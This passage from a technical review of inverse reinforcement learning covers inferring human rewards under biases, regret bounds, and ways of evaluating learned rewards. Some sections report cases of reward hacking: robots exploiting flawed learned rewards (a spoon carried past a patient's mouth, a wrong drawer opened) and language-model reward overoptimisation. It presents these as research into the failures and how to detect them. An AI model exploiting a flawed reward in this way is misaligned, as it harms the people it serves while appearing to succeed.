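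Paul Christiano had made a related argument in a 2015 essay, *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He imagines a robot with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, including how she would answer questions about her preferences. The robot has nothing left to learn about her behaviour, but it still has to decide which parts of it are mistakes. Predicting her accurately isn't enough, because a perfectly accurate model would only let the robot copy her, mistakes included. Christiano calls the model of her errors "the main affair" because it determines what the robot should do differently from her.

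He accepts that a simple error model is good enough for narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, but doubts that it would be enough for designing a city or running a company. He also doesn't expect a full model of human imperfections to be any easier to write than a full model of human behaviour. The theorem still allows the robot to learn part of such a model, but only with some further assumption or another kind of data.

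### Learning the planner with a neural network

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the whole planner. They give the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. She underestimated the work, but a robot that assumes hyperbolic discounting might infer that she enjoys long nights of writing. It might then delete her draft so that she can write it again.

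The planner is a neural network called a value iteration network. It takes a map of a gridworld and a reward for each square, and outputs a policy. The network's layers imitate ten rounds of the Bellman update, but training can change the calculation, so the network can learn to plan in a biased way. Once the planner is fixed, the same gradient method can adjust the rewards until the network outputs the behaviour that the robot observed.

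Shah and colleagues assume that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. This isn't enough by itself, since someone could be anti-rational everywhere, so they tested two further assumptions separately:

- **Some rewards are known.** The robot sees 7,000 gridworlds in which it knows what the person wants and trains the planner on them. It then infers the rewards in 1,000 others.
- **The person is close to optimal.** The robot first trains the planner to imitate a simulated optimal agent. It then adjusts the planner and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour in 8,000 gridworlds, without knowing any of the rewards.

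All six people were simulated. Five had a bias: naive hyperbolic discounting, sophisticated hyperbolic discounting, short-sightedness, overconfidence that the most likely result will happen, or the corresponding underconfidence. The sixth had none. Each was simulated both with and without random noise. The score is the true reward earned by a robot that plans optimally for the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum possible. The table averages the published scores over the six people in each column.

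| Method | Without noise | With noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained to assume optimality | 86.6 | 47.4 | 67.0 |
| Network trained to assume noisy rationality | 74.6 | 84.8 | 79.7 |
| Network that learns the planner, some rewards known | 86.6 | 92.5 | 89.5 |
| Network that learns the planner, person close to optimal | 87.0 | 85.8 | 86.4 |
| Exact planner, no learning of biases | 95.8 | 48.1 | 71.9 |

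Learning the planner gained about 10 points over assuming noisy rationality when some rewards were known, and about 7 when none were. Part of this gain comes from learning how noisy the person is rather than how she is biased. For people whose behaviour had no noise, the learned planners did no better than the network that assumed optimality.

Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from planning with a neural network is much larger than the benefit of learning biases. That fits the results without noise, where an exact planner that learned nothing about biases scored about 9 points more than either learned planner. But when people's behaviour was noisy, the exact planner's score fell to 48.1%, apparently because it treated them as close to optimal. So the exact planner is better only if its assumption about noise is roughly right.

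Another test illustrates the obstacle described in the previous section. When Shah and colleagues skipped the initial training on an optimal agent, but still adjusted the planner and the rewards together, the score fell from 86.4% to 2.6%. It was 2.6% for all twelve people, so the inferred rewards seem to have been unrelated to what each person wanted. Yet this version predicted behaviour better. In new gridworlds with the walls moved, it predicted 72.4% of the optimal person's actions, compared with 63.6% for the version with the initial training. As Christiano had argued, a more accurate model of behaviour isn't necessarily a better guide to what someone wants.

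### Calibrating on tasks with a known reward

Knowing the reward in some tasks also helps with the much simpler problem of estimating β. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2023), Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues gave each person a few rewards to pursue and asked for feedback. They then chose the β that made this feedback most probable, with a separate value for each type of feedback. One person can have a low β for demonstrations and a high β for comparisons, because steering a robot through a task may be harder than choosing the better of two paths.

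In simulations with noisily rational people, the estimated β worked about as well as the true one. Using β = 1 for everyone did much worse when people were noisier than that. Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it, as *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* later found. If the values of two options differ by 1, a robot that assumes β = 5 gives the person only a 0.7% chance of choosing the worse one, compared with 27% at β = 1. A single mistake can therefore make the robot that assumes β = 5 reject the true reward.

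Calibration also offers some protection against sign errors, where the robot infers the opposite of what someone wants. Suppose again that a person picks the worse of two options 75% of the time. If the robot knows which option is worse and β can't be negative, the best-fitting β is 0, so the robot will ignore her choices. If β can be negative, the robot could instead treat the option she picks as the one she probably likes less. Both versions rely on her making the same mistakes when she pursues her own goals as she made during calibration.

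Ghosal and colleagues found that this kind of consistency depends on the bias. For short-sighted people, the best β was nearly the same whatever their reward was, and estimating it usually improved the inferred reward. Estimating β also helped with people who care mostly about the best moment. For optimists, the best β varied more from one reward to another, and estimating it didn't help. Even where estimating β helped, a robot that knew the exact bias often did much better.

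Ghosal and colleagues also tested the method on seven people. Each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five rewards in a gridworld, where slippery controls made the demonstrations difficult. Estimating β from four of the rewards helped in inferring the fifth from demonstrations, but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was especially large when the robot could choose which type of feedback to request, because it could then avoid relying on demonstrations from someone who found them hard. But the researchers had told people which rewards to pursue. A robot in someone's home would have to persuade them to practise on goals that aren't their own, or work with goals it already knows.

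Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, assume that the robot knows the reward in every task and try to infer only what a driver fails to notice. In their model, the driver picks a set of objects to pay attention to and plans as if nothing else were there. The probability of each set is proportional to the exponential of

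value of the resulting plan − number of objects + bias

so she tends to notice whatever matters for her plan, unless a habit interferes. Suppose she has a bias of −10 against noticing ice. If noticing a patch would improve her plan by 5, the sum changes by 5 − 1 − 10 = −6, and she almost always overlooks it. If it would improve her plan by 30, the sum changes by +19, and she almost always sees it.

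The robot looks for the biases that make her driving most probable. In a test with 1,000 simulated drivers on a small grid, it recovered biases about ice and traffic cones well but biases about parked cars poorly. Hitting a parked car carried a penalty of 100 and ended the trip, while no bias was stronger than 50. Even a driver with a strong bias towards ignoring parked cars would notice one in her way, so her driving revealed little about that bias.

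Banerjee and colleagues also show that a robot can sometimes detect that its human model is wrong. They applied standard IRL to a driver who tends to overlook ice, with a liking for ice, random noise or a different discount factor as the possible explanations for her route. The best-fitting model behaved much more randomly than the driver and sometimes failed to reach the goal. It also mostly visited one of two ice patches, although she had crossed both about equally often. This is compatible with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, under which any reward can fit a person's behaviour if it is paired with a suitable planner. The theorem does not imply that a particular planner can produce any behaviour. However, the comparison considered only a few possible rewards, and a more flexible reward might have fitted better.

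The method also worked in ten traffic scenes recorded by the self-driving car company Waymo, where 12 minutes of driving were enough to estimate three biases about how other vehicles move. Although the scenes were real, the drivers whose biases the method inferred were simulated. Banerjee and colleagues also chose the list of possible biases in advance, so the method would miss any bias not on the list.

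### Limiting how badly a person can choose

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) infers rewards from several people's behaviour without modelling their biases. It assumes a limit, ε, on how much reward each person loses by not acting optimally. Each person's behaviour then rules out every reward under which she would be losing more than ε. The rewards that no one's behaviour rules out form the feasible reward set.

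A single choice in the hall shows how the limit works. Kim and colleagues rescale rewards so that none is negative and they add up to 1. When the detour takes 2 minutes, the owner goes round on 73% of days. If crossing were better by d, she would lose 0.73d on average, and if going round were better by d, she would lose 0.27d. With ε = 0.1, crossing can be better by at most 0.14, and going round by at most 0.37. The limit therefore rules out a strong liking for the carpet combined with an anti-rational planner, but it allows a weak liking or no preference.

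To pick one reward from this set, Kim and colleagues compare the people with a baseline policy assumed to be worse, such as acting at random. They choose the reward under which the people outperform the baseline by the most. The owner goes round more often than she would at random, so under the chosen reward, going round is better by 0.37, which has the right sign. The sign would be wrong for someone who picks the worse option 75% of the time, because she does worse than random.

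With several people, the method can work even if none of them is close to optimal, as long as they are good at different things. Kim and colleagues tested this in a grid with 20 shortcut portals. Each simulated person knew only one portal and otherwise walked. With one person, the route that was optimal under the inferred reward fell short of the best possible by 0.389. With 20 people, the gap shrank to 0.043. For a maximum entropy method, it stayed at about 0.55 because the method rewarded the walking that most people did most of the time.

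They also trained a small language model to rate answers to arithmetic problems that required five software tools. Each of five artificial demonstrators could use only one tool correctly. The model rated the correct answer above a slightly wrong one 70% of the time on average, compared with 32% for the maximum entropy method. Random guessing would score 50%, so training with the maximum entropy method had taught the model to rate the errors higher.

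Neither test involved people. The method also needs somebody to supply the limits. The set may exclude the true reward if ε is too small, and may include almost anything if ε is too large. When nobody knows the right value, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with a large one and lowering it while checking the results. But that check requires evidence of what good behaviour is, which again has to come from outside the observed behaviour.

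### Testing for a bias by changing the outcome

The methods so far leave the person's surroundings as they are, but *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who can change them. A simulated user repeatedly chooses among options, each with its own fixed chance of success. She learns these chances from experience, but a bias may distort how she perceives the results. The observer sees only her choices.

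If a person's bias never changes, an observer who sees only her choices can't detect it. Suppose one café serves a good meal 80% of the time and another 40%, but a customer mistakes every good meal for a bad one and every bad meal for a good one. She will come to prefer the worse café. An unbiased person would make the same choices if the cafés' success rates were 20% and 60%. Biechy and colleagues prove that every fixed bias of this kind has an unbiased counterpart like this. In their simulations, classifiers that saw up to 800 choices did no better than guessing, but an observer who also saw the outcomes could tell the users apart.

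With confirmation bias, the surer a user is that an option is good, the more likely she is to perceive its failure as a success. This can keep her with a worse option forever. In one simulation, biased users lost 17 times as much reward over 1,000 choices as unbiased ones. Because the bias depends on what the user already believes, an observer can test for it by making an option she trusts fail repeatedly. An unbiased user gives up on the option, while a biased one hardly notices the failures and keeps choosing it.

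In the simulations, after 16 forced failures, an observer could identify the type of user from the next choice about 95% of the time, if both types were equally common. When users were free to leave the failing option, reaching the same accuracy took 27 rounds, but unbiased users suffered fewer than 10 forced failures on average. The test requires an option that the user already trusts, and the observer must know what form the bias would take. It can fail for a fixed bias. For example, if a user perceives every failure correctly but overlooks some successes, the observer learns nothing from the forced failures about what she overlooks.

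Biechy and colleagues tested simulated users and language models, not people. They say that 16 failures in a row would frustrate a real user or drive her away, and that developers should never fabricate outcomes. Any test on people should have their consent, involve low stakes and use evidence they can check. It would also have to allow for users who are right to stay, since someone who goes back to a café after several bad meals may remember how good it usually is.

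## How a wrong reward turns into wrong behaviour

None of these methods is certain to recover a person's weights exactly, so a robot will usually act on weights that are at least slightly wrong. The resulting harm depends on the size of the error and on what the robot can do.

### From the weights to the regret

Let μ stand for a policy's feature expectations. When the reward is a weighted sum of features with true weights θ, the policy earns θ·μ. Call the feature expectations of the best policy μ*, and those of the policy the robot follows μ̂. The regret is therefore

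regret = θ·(μ* − μ̂)

The robot follows the best policy for its inferred weights, θ̂. Under those weights no other policy earns more, so θ̂·(μ* − μ̂) is zero or negative. Subtracting it from the regret can't make the result smaller, which gives an upper limit:

regret ≤ (θ − θ̂)·(μ* − μ̂)

To calculate the limit on regret, we multiply the error in each feature's weight by the difference in that feature between the two policies, then add the results. For example, the robot in the hall gives a carpet crossing a weight of −0.5 instead of −2. When the detour takes 3 extra minutes, the best policy takes it, but the robot crosses the carpet. The weight on minutes is right, the weight on crossings is off by 1.5, and the policies differ by one crossing, so the regret can be at most 1.5. The actual regret is 0.5.

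An error in a feature's weight does no harm if the feature is the same under every available policy. Averaging gave the eight coat hooks in the hall a large positive weight, but this doesn't matter while the robot can't change the number of hooks. If someone gives the robot a drill and a box of hooks, the same error could lead it to cover the wall with hooks.

If we don't yet know which policy the robot will follow, we can use a looser limit on regret, which is the length of θ − θ̂ times the largest distance between the feature expectations of any two available policies. This limit can be far too pessimistic. For example, if all the inferred weights are ten times too large, the limit is large even though the robot still picks the best route.

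### The cyclist and the driver

Averaging gave busy roads a weight of +1 for the cyclist who dislikes them. A robot that plans her trips with this weight always takes the route with three busy roads, which has a true reward of −3. She averages −1.425 per trip, and someone choosing at random averages −2. The robot learned only from her, but it does much worse because she takes that route, the worst one, on only 9% of her trips.

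For the driver, the averaged weights are 0.86 for a fast route and 0.52 for a toll, so the robot takes a fast route with a toll.

| Who chooses the route | Cyclist's true reward | Driver's true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who always takes the best route | −1 | 3 |
| The person herself | −1.425 | 2.20 |
| Someone choosing at random | −2 | 1 |
| Robot with averaged weights | −3 | 2 |
| Robot with weights from one Newton step | −1 | 3 |

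The driver's robot has the weight on speed wrong by 2.14 and the weight on tolls wrong by 1.52. Only the toll error affects the limit on regret, because the robot's route and the best route are both fast. The limit is therefore 1.52, and the actual regret is 1.

One Newton step is enough to find the best route in both examples, even though it underestimates how many tolls a fast route is worth to the driver. That error would matter on other roads. For example, if the only options were a slow free route and a fast one with two tolls, the robot would take the slow one and lose 1 unit of reward.

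### When the weights are wrong but the behaviour is good

A robot can avoid most of this risk by matching the person's feature expectations instead of maximising the inferred reward. It then gets as much reward as she does, but can't get more.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers*, by Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia, applies this idea to a robot that watches many people, called teachers. The paper assumes that each teacher acts optimally for their own weights, which are the true weights plus some random error. A policy that matches the teachers' average feature expectations earns nearly as much true reward as the teachers do on average. The maximum entropy method of Ziebart and colleagues and the apprenticeship learning algorithm of Abbeel and Ng both produce such policies.

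The theorem can require many teachers. With two features, γ = 0.9 and rewards scaled so that no policy can earn more than about 14, it requires about 53,000 teachers, each observed for at least 36 steps, to come within 1 of their average with 95% probability. Noothigattu and colleagues note that some applications have this much data, such as a system for ethical dilemmas that learned from 1.3 million people.

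Matching the teachers' average is useful only if that average is good. If the errors in their weights are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the expected regret is at most proportional to σd, where d is the number of features. This follows from the limit on regret. A teacher's weights differ from the true ones by a distance of about σ√d, and if no feature exceeds 1 at any step, two policies' feature expectations can differ by at most 2√d/(1 − γ). Multiplying the two gives 2dσ/(1 − γ). This limit applies to each teacher separately, so different teachers' errors don't have to cancel out.

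Adding more teachers doesn't remove this regret, because some of them act on worse weights. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that in the worst case no algorithm can do better than the teachers' average, even with unlimited observations. In their example, the teachers choose among three actions, and exactly a third of them favour each one, although only one is best under the true weights. A different set of true weights, with a different best action, would split the teachers in the same way, so the robot can't infer from their choices which action is best.

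The guarantee applies to the policy that matches the teachers but not to the reward that produced it, so a robot loses this protection if it searches for the policy that earns the most under the inferred weights. The result also assumes that the teachers make no mistakes in pursuing what they want, so it doesn't cover the biases described in earlier sections.

### Optimising a wrong reward more strongly

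Lindner and colleagues saw this difference in the leaping and balancing cheetahs they trained with Deep RLSP. When they optimised the final rewards much more thoroughly than they had during learning, the leaping cheetah jumped erratically, and the balancing one tended to fall over or do forward flips.

During learning, each update of the cheetah's policy used only 10,000 simulated steps, compared with the two million the researchers generally used to optimise a finished reward. In preliminary tests, longer updates made the policies from the two stages more alike, probably because a better-optimised policy reveals more of a reward's flaws while the method can still correct them. However, longer updates took too much computation to test properly. Strong optimisation also produced the good scores for running in the earlier table, so it isn't always harmful.

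The driver's averaged weights can produce the same pattern. Suppose a new fast route with two tolls opens, so its true value to her is 3 − 2 = 1. A robot picks among the eleven routes by the noisy rule, using the averaged weights and β, which here describes how strongly the robot optimises rather than how well the person chooses.

| Robot's β | Average true reward |
|---|---|
| 0 (random choice) | 1.00 |
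| 1 | 1.43 |
| 2 | 1.54 |
| 3 | 1.46 |
| 5 | 1.24 |
| 10 | 1.02 |
| No limit | 1.00 |

At first the robot mostly stops taking slow routes, which is what the driver wants. Once it rarely takes them, it can raise its inferred reward further only by switching from routes with one toll or none to the route with two. By the end, it does no better than if it chose routes at random, although its inferred reward has risen throughout.

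*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains this pattern geometrically. (Goodhart's law is the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target.) The paper describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The possible policies form a solid with flat faces, and any reward function points in one direction through it. If the true and the inferred reward point less than 90 degrees apart, moving in the inferred direction at first raises both. For the driver, the angle is about 47 degrees. But when the policy reaches a face of the solid, it can't continue straight, so it moves along the face. The new direction may lower the true reward while raising the inferred one.

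Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small simulated environments with randomly generated rewards. For each true reward, they constructed a series of wrong ones, each further from it than the last. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. In the others it did not, often because the wrong reward was close enough to the true one. The percentage depends on how they generated the rewards, so it is a poor estimate of how often the problem occurs in practice.

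They also propose a rule for stopping early. If somebody knows the largest possible angle between the two rewards, the robot can stop improving its policy once the inferred reward rises too slowly to guarantee that the true reward is rising too. This prevented the decline in every experiment. But because the rule guards against the worst possible true reward within that angle, it often stopped too soon and lost, on average, between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment.

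For language models, the right stopping point also depends on the amount of data. In 2023, Gao, Schulman and Hilton had found that the true reward first rises with the square root of how far training moves a model from its starting point, measured by the KL divergence, and then declines. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the number of comparisons used to learn the reward. If K is the divergence and M the number of comparisons, the best achievable gain is roughly proportional to

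√min(log M, K)

Training the model beyond a K of about log M brings no further benefit and may do harm. Collecting more comparisons helps only slowly. Going from a thousand to a million doubles log M, so training can safely go about twice as far, but the gain grows by a factor of only 1.4. The formula fits the experiments closely, although a large language model gave the preferences instead of people.

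### Rewards that match the data for the wrong reason

A learned reward can rank nearly all observed behaviour correctly and still lead to bad behaviour. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, showed this in three simulated tasks where a robot arm reaches for a target, feeds a patient with a spoon, or scratches an itch. For each task, they trained a neural network to learn the reward from 52,326 comparisons between pairs of movements, then trained a policy on the learned reward. The comparisons followed the true reward exactly, so human error did not cause the bad behaviour.

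| Task | Correct on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

These policies scored higher on the learned rewards than the policies trained on the true rewards did, so poor policy training doesn't explain the robots' failures.

In the feeding task, nearly all the observed movements brought the spoon towards the mouth from the front. The true reward depends on the spoon's distance to the mouth, but the network mostly learned to reward moving the spoon towards the back of the head. If the spoon starts 10 cm in front of the mouth, moving it to the mouth increases both rewards. Moving it further back increases only the learned reward, so the robot takes the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head. Tien and colleagues call this causal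 confusion because the network relies on something that happened to accompany the real cause of the preferences.

The reaching arm folded up and spun very fast. In the training data, faster movements had received slightly higher rewards, so the network had learned a slight liking for speed. On ordinary movements this hardly mattered. But the limit on regret multiplies each error by how far the policies differ on that feature, and a spinning arm is much faster than anything in the data. (The limit applies exactly only to weighted sums of features, but the same reasoning holds here.)

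Removing features that didn't belong in the reward, such as the speeds of the joints, made the reaching arm much better. It didn't fix the feeding robot, whose error concerned the position of the spoon, which does belong in the reward. Leaving out a relevant feature did more harm. When the network's input left out the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled what was on it, and its success rate was 4%. A robot trained on the true reward with the same limited input succeeded 99% of the time, so the missing information was needed only to learn the reward.

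Tien and colleagues also tried penalising the robot for leaving the range of behaviour in the data, but it performed worse because it exploited the penalty too. When the simulated people answered by the noisy rule with β = 1, the robots performed far worse than they did with perfect answers, even though the networks trained on the noisy answers were at least as accurate on new comparisons.

Anyone watching the robots in these tests would have noticed the failure, but Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, found a case that even the success rate did not reveal. They trained a robot to open the middle one of several drawers, using an existing reward model that scores camera images. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the robot also opened the wrong drawer and failed the task 10.9 points more often. Training on the true outcome instead raised success by 13.9 points and left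 wrong-drawer failures almost unchanged.

Successes and wrong-drawer failures both rose because most of the robot's early attempts opened no drawer and scored badly. This kind of training multiplies each outcome's share by the exponential of its score, then rescales the shares to add up to one. The robot began with 17.2% successes and 14.1% wrong-drawer failures. If the scores double both shares relative to other failures, they become about 26% and 21%. An outcome can therefore become more common without ever scoring higher than success, as long as it scores higher than the outcomes it replaces.

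The effect also appeared on a physical robot, where wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% of trials. Luo and colleagues largely removed it by scoring each attempt again on images in which the objects not mentioned in the instruction were back in their original places. Opening the wrong drawer then no longer looked like progress. This fix works only if the instruction makes clear which objects matter, but nobody mentioned many of the harms in the earlier examples, such as broken vases.

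### New surroundings

An error that does no harm where the robot learned the reward can lead to bad choices elsewhere. Suppose the robot watches the owner of the hall only on days when the detour takes 2 minutes. As the first section showed, weights of 0 per minute and −1 per crossing fit those days perfectly, although the true weights are −0.5 and −2. The two errors cancel out when the robot compares the routes, so it correctly takes the detour. If it then moves to a building where the detour takes 20 minutes, it still takes the detour, for a true reward of −10, when crossing would have given −2. The regret is 8, and watching the owner on more 2-minute days would not have prevented it.

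*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives a general version of this result for noisily rational behaviour. For each environment, it calculates how much the best noisy policy changes when the weights change in a given direction. If the policy doesn't change, watching the person in that environment reveals nothing about that direction. This happens in the 2-minute hall when the weights per minute and per crossing move together.

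The regret in a new environment then has two parts. One comes from directions that the observed environments reveal, and it shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. The other comes from directions that matter in the new environment but in none of the observed ones. More demonstrations in the same environments leave this second part unchanged, so to reduce it the robot needs to see the person act in a different environment.

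The paper therefore lets the robot choose the environment in which it watches the person. It picks the one that would give it the most information about the directions it is least certain of. In the hall, it would ask the owner to move some furniture and show it a day with a 6-minute detour.

In one test, the robot could choose to watch demonstrations in any of ten randomly generated environments, which differed by varying amounts. The researchers then measured its worst regret, including the maximum entropy model's bonus for randomness, across 1,000 environments it had never seen. After 100 demonstrations, the worst regret was 0.126 for a robot that chose which environment to watch, 0.196 for one that took the environments in turn, and 0.244 for one that learned a reward in a single environment. Copying behaviour from a single environment gave 0.200, so in this test imitation did better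 in new environments than a reward learned in just one.

The advantage was larger in a set of 100 mazes, where the robot did as well with 20 demonstrations when it chose the mazes as it did with 100 when it took them in turn. It often chose mazes where no goal could be reached. These are informative because a noisily rational person who can't reach any goal moves at random, which shows that she has no preference among the other squares. The demonstrators in both tests were simulated and followed the noisy rule exactly, with a β that the robot knew. A real person stuck in an unsolvable maze might behave differently.

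All of this assumes that the robot works out a new policy for each environment. If it keeps using a policy it learned elsewhere, it may behave wrongly even when the reward is correct. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) describes a known case from the video game CoinRun. Agents were correctly rewarded for reaching the coin, but because the coin was always on the right during training, they could learn to run to the right instead.

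## How reward inference methods are tested

Most of these experiments used a computer program in place of a real person. Researchers chose a reward, calculated how someone with that reward would behave, and gave only the behaviour to the method they were testing. They then compared the inferred reward with the one they had chosen. They can't make that comparison for a real person, because nobody knows that person's true reward.

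Chan and colleagues imagine a study that collects pairs of behaviour and reward from real people. The experimenters would have to infer each person's reward from what she does or says, so even if they asked her directly, they would need to know her biases. If they were wrong about those biases, a method that made the same mistake would pass the test.

Testing a method on a simulated person shows whether it works when its assumptions are true and how badly it fails when researchers deliberately break one, but not how often real people break them. If the simulated owner of the hall follows the noisy rule with β = 1, and the method assumes exactly that, the test mostly checks the method's calculations. Skalse and Abate cite Orsini and colleagues (2021) as evidence that data from real people differ detectably from data generated with the standard human models.

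A compromise is to give real people a reward to pursue, as Knox and colleagues did in their delivery task and Ghosal and colleagues in their gridworld. The researchers then know the reward, and the participants make real mistakes. But someone collecting points for an experimenter may plan more carefully or less carefully than she does at home.

### Comparing weights

The simplest measure is the distance between the inferred weights θ̂ and the true weights θ:

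‖θ̂ − θ‖ = √Σ(θ̂ᵢ − θᵢ)²

Another is the cosine similarity, which ignores the overall size of the weights:

cosine = θ̂·θ / (‖θ̂‖ ‖θ‖)

It is 1 if the two sets of weights point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For the owner of the hall, whose true weights are −0.5 per minute and −2 per crossing, the two measures give the following results.

| Inferred weights (per minute, per crossing) | Distance | Cosine similarity |
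|---|---|---|
| −5, −20 (all ten times too large) | 18.6 | 1.00 |
| −0.5, −0.5 (crossing too cheap) | 1.5 | 0.86 |
| −0.5, −10 (crossing too dear) | 8.0 | 0.98 |
| −0.5, +2 (sign reversed) | 4.0 | −0.88 |

The first row is the worst by distance, even though a robot with those weights always takes the best route. By cosine, the worst is instead the row with the reversed sign.

But the cosine depends on the units. Suppose a method infers the correct weight for the carpet but wrongly infers that the owner enjoys walking, with a weight of +0.5 per minute. The cosine is 0.88. If the programmer measures walking in seconds instead, both the true and the inferred weights on walking become 60 times smaller, and the same error gives a cosine above 0.9999.

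### Log loss

Chan and colleagues used log loss to score methods that give a probability to every candidate reward instead of picking one. Log loss is −ln P(θ | behaviour), where θ is the true reward. If the human model is correct and the true rewards occur as often as the prior implies, the average log loss equals the prior's uncertainty minus the information the behaviour gives about the reward. Information can't be negative, so the average can't be higher than the prior's. Chan and colleagues sometimes got a higher loss than the prior's when they modelled biased people as noisily rational, so the wrong human model was the cause.

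Log loss doesn't depend on which wrong rewards the robot believes in. Suppose two robots each give the owner's true weights a probability of 50%. The first gives the other 50% to a weight of −1.9 per crossing, which is nearly right, and the second gives it to +2. Both have a log loss of 0.69.

The measure also requires the true reward to be one of the candidates. Researchers can arrange this in a simulation, but a real person's weights are unlikely to match any candidate exactly.

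### Testing what the robot does

The usual test is to train a policy on the inferred reward and calculate its regret. Regret matters directly, but Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, point out that this test can fail a correct reward if the training algorithm doesn't find a good policy for it, and can pass a wrong reward if the errors don't affect behaviour in the test environment. Suppose a person prefers A to B and B to C, but the robot infers that she prefers A to C and C to B. The robot goes to A, and its regret is zero. If A later becomes unreachable, it goes to C, which she likes least.

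Testing in a changed environment can reveal such errors. Gleave and colleagues used several methods to learn rewards in a simulated maze, then trained new policies on each reward, both in the original maze and in one with the wall moved. The table shows the average true reward over nine training runs, and numbers closer to zero are better.

| Reward used for training | Original maze | Changed maze |
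|---|---|---|
| True reward | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Learned from numerical ratings | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Learned from comparisons | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| Adversarial IRL, reward depends on the state | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial IRL, reward depends on state and action | −30.7 | −29.0 |

Adversarial IRL trains a policy and a reward together. In the original maze, the policies trained this way scored −5.43 and −5.05, about as well as a policy trained on the true reward. Someone who tested only those policies would have concluded that the rewards were good. The rewards apparently worked for the movements those policies made but not for the movements of a new policy that was still learning.

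In the changed maze, a policy trained on the reward learned from comparisons earned more true reward than a policy trained on the true reward itself. Training on the true reward must therefore have failed to find the best policy, so the score partly measures how well the training algorithm works.

Testing a reward in a changed environment also reveals only some of its errors, depending on what changes. Gleave and colleagues describe two hand-written rewards, Path and Cliff, that have the same best policy in a small grid where every move works as intended. If the agent can slip, the best policy for Cliff takes a different row, accepting a penalty of 1 to stay clear of a cliff with a penalty of 4. A test that only moved a wall might not reveal this difference.

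### Comparing rewards without training a policy

Gleave and colleagues therefore proposed comparing the inferred reward with the true one directly, while ignoring differences that can't affect the best policy. Their measure is the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC. It first removes potential shaping by replacing the reward for each move with

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

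where E is an average, and the capital letters A, S and S′ stand for actions and states drawn at random.

The kitchen from the first section shows how this works. With γ = 0.9, shaping added 9 for entering the kitchen, −1 for staying there and −10 for leaving. Suppose the house has only a kitchen and a hall, each equally likely in the random draws, and there is no other reward. Moves that start in the kitchen then have an average reward of −5.5, moves that start in the hall have an average of 4.5, and the average of all moves is −0.5. The adjusted reward for entering the kitchen is

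9 + 0.9 × (−5.5) − 4.5 − 0.9 × (−0.5) = 0

so the apparent love of entering kitchens disappears.

The second step calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a collection of moves and converts it into a distance:

EPIC distance = √((1 − ρ)/2)

Correlation ignores scale, so a reward ten times too large is still at distance 0 from the true reward. The distance is 0.71 between unrelated rewards and 1 between exact opposites. It is 0.27 between Path and Cliff, although testing them in the grid without slipping would have shown no difference.

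Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance limits the regret, even in an environment where nobody has tested the reward. The limit is

regret ≤ 16K‖R‖ × distance / (1 − γ)

where ‖R‖ is the size of the true reward and K is larger when the collection of moves covers the policies' behaviour poorly. With 10 states, 2 actions, γ = 0.99 and evenly spread moves, K can be as high as 200. The distance is then multiplied by 320,000 times the size of the reward, so only a minuscule distance would guarantee anything.

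EPIC was much more useful in the maze than this limit suggests. When Gleave and colleagues measured it on random movements, the two rewards that worked had distances of 0.04 and 0.07 from the true reward, and the two that failed had distances of 0.57 and 0.78.

They also designed a wrong reward that the measure would rate as close to the true one. It equals the true reward everywhere except at one spot behind the wall, where it is higher than at the goal. Random movements rarely reach that spot, so the EPIC distance was only 0.017, less than for any of the learned rewards. A policy trained on this reward scored −30.4. When they added an expert's movements to the random ones, some movements passed the wall and then strayed from the goal, and the distance rose to 0.397. The result of an EPIC comparison therefore depends on whether the chosen movements cover the places where the reward might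 be wrong.

### Impossible moves and a disagreement between measures

The random draws in EPIC can pair states that no action connects. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. Such moves never appear in training, so the learned reward's values for them are arbitrary, but they still affect the EPIC distance.

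Wulfe and colleagues' alternative is the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance, or DARD. It uses a model of what actions do, so that the averages contain moves that are possible or nearly so:

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)]

Here S′ is a state that could follow s, and S″ is one that could follow s′. The final step uses the same correlation as EPIC.

One experiment compared the measures on a simulated robot arm that reaches for a target. One reward came from numerical ratings of single moves and another from comparisons between movements. The table gives averages over five runs, and the distances were measured on random movements. A policy trained on the true reward earned 82.4.

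| Learned from | EPIC distance | DARD distance | True reward earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical ratings | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82.3 |
| Comparisons | 0.165 | 0.064 | 32.8 |

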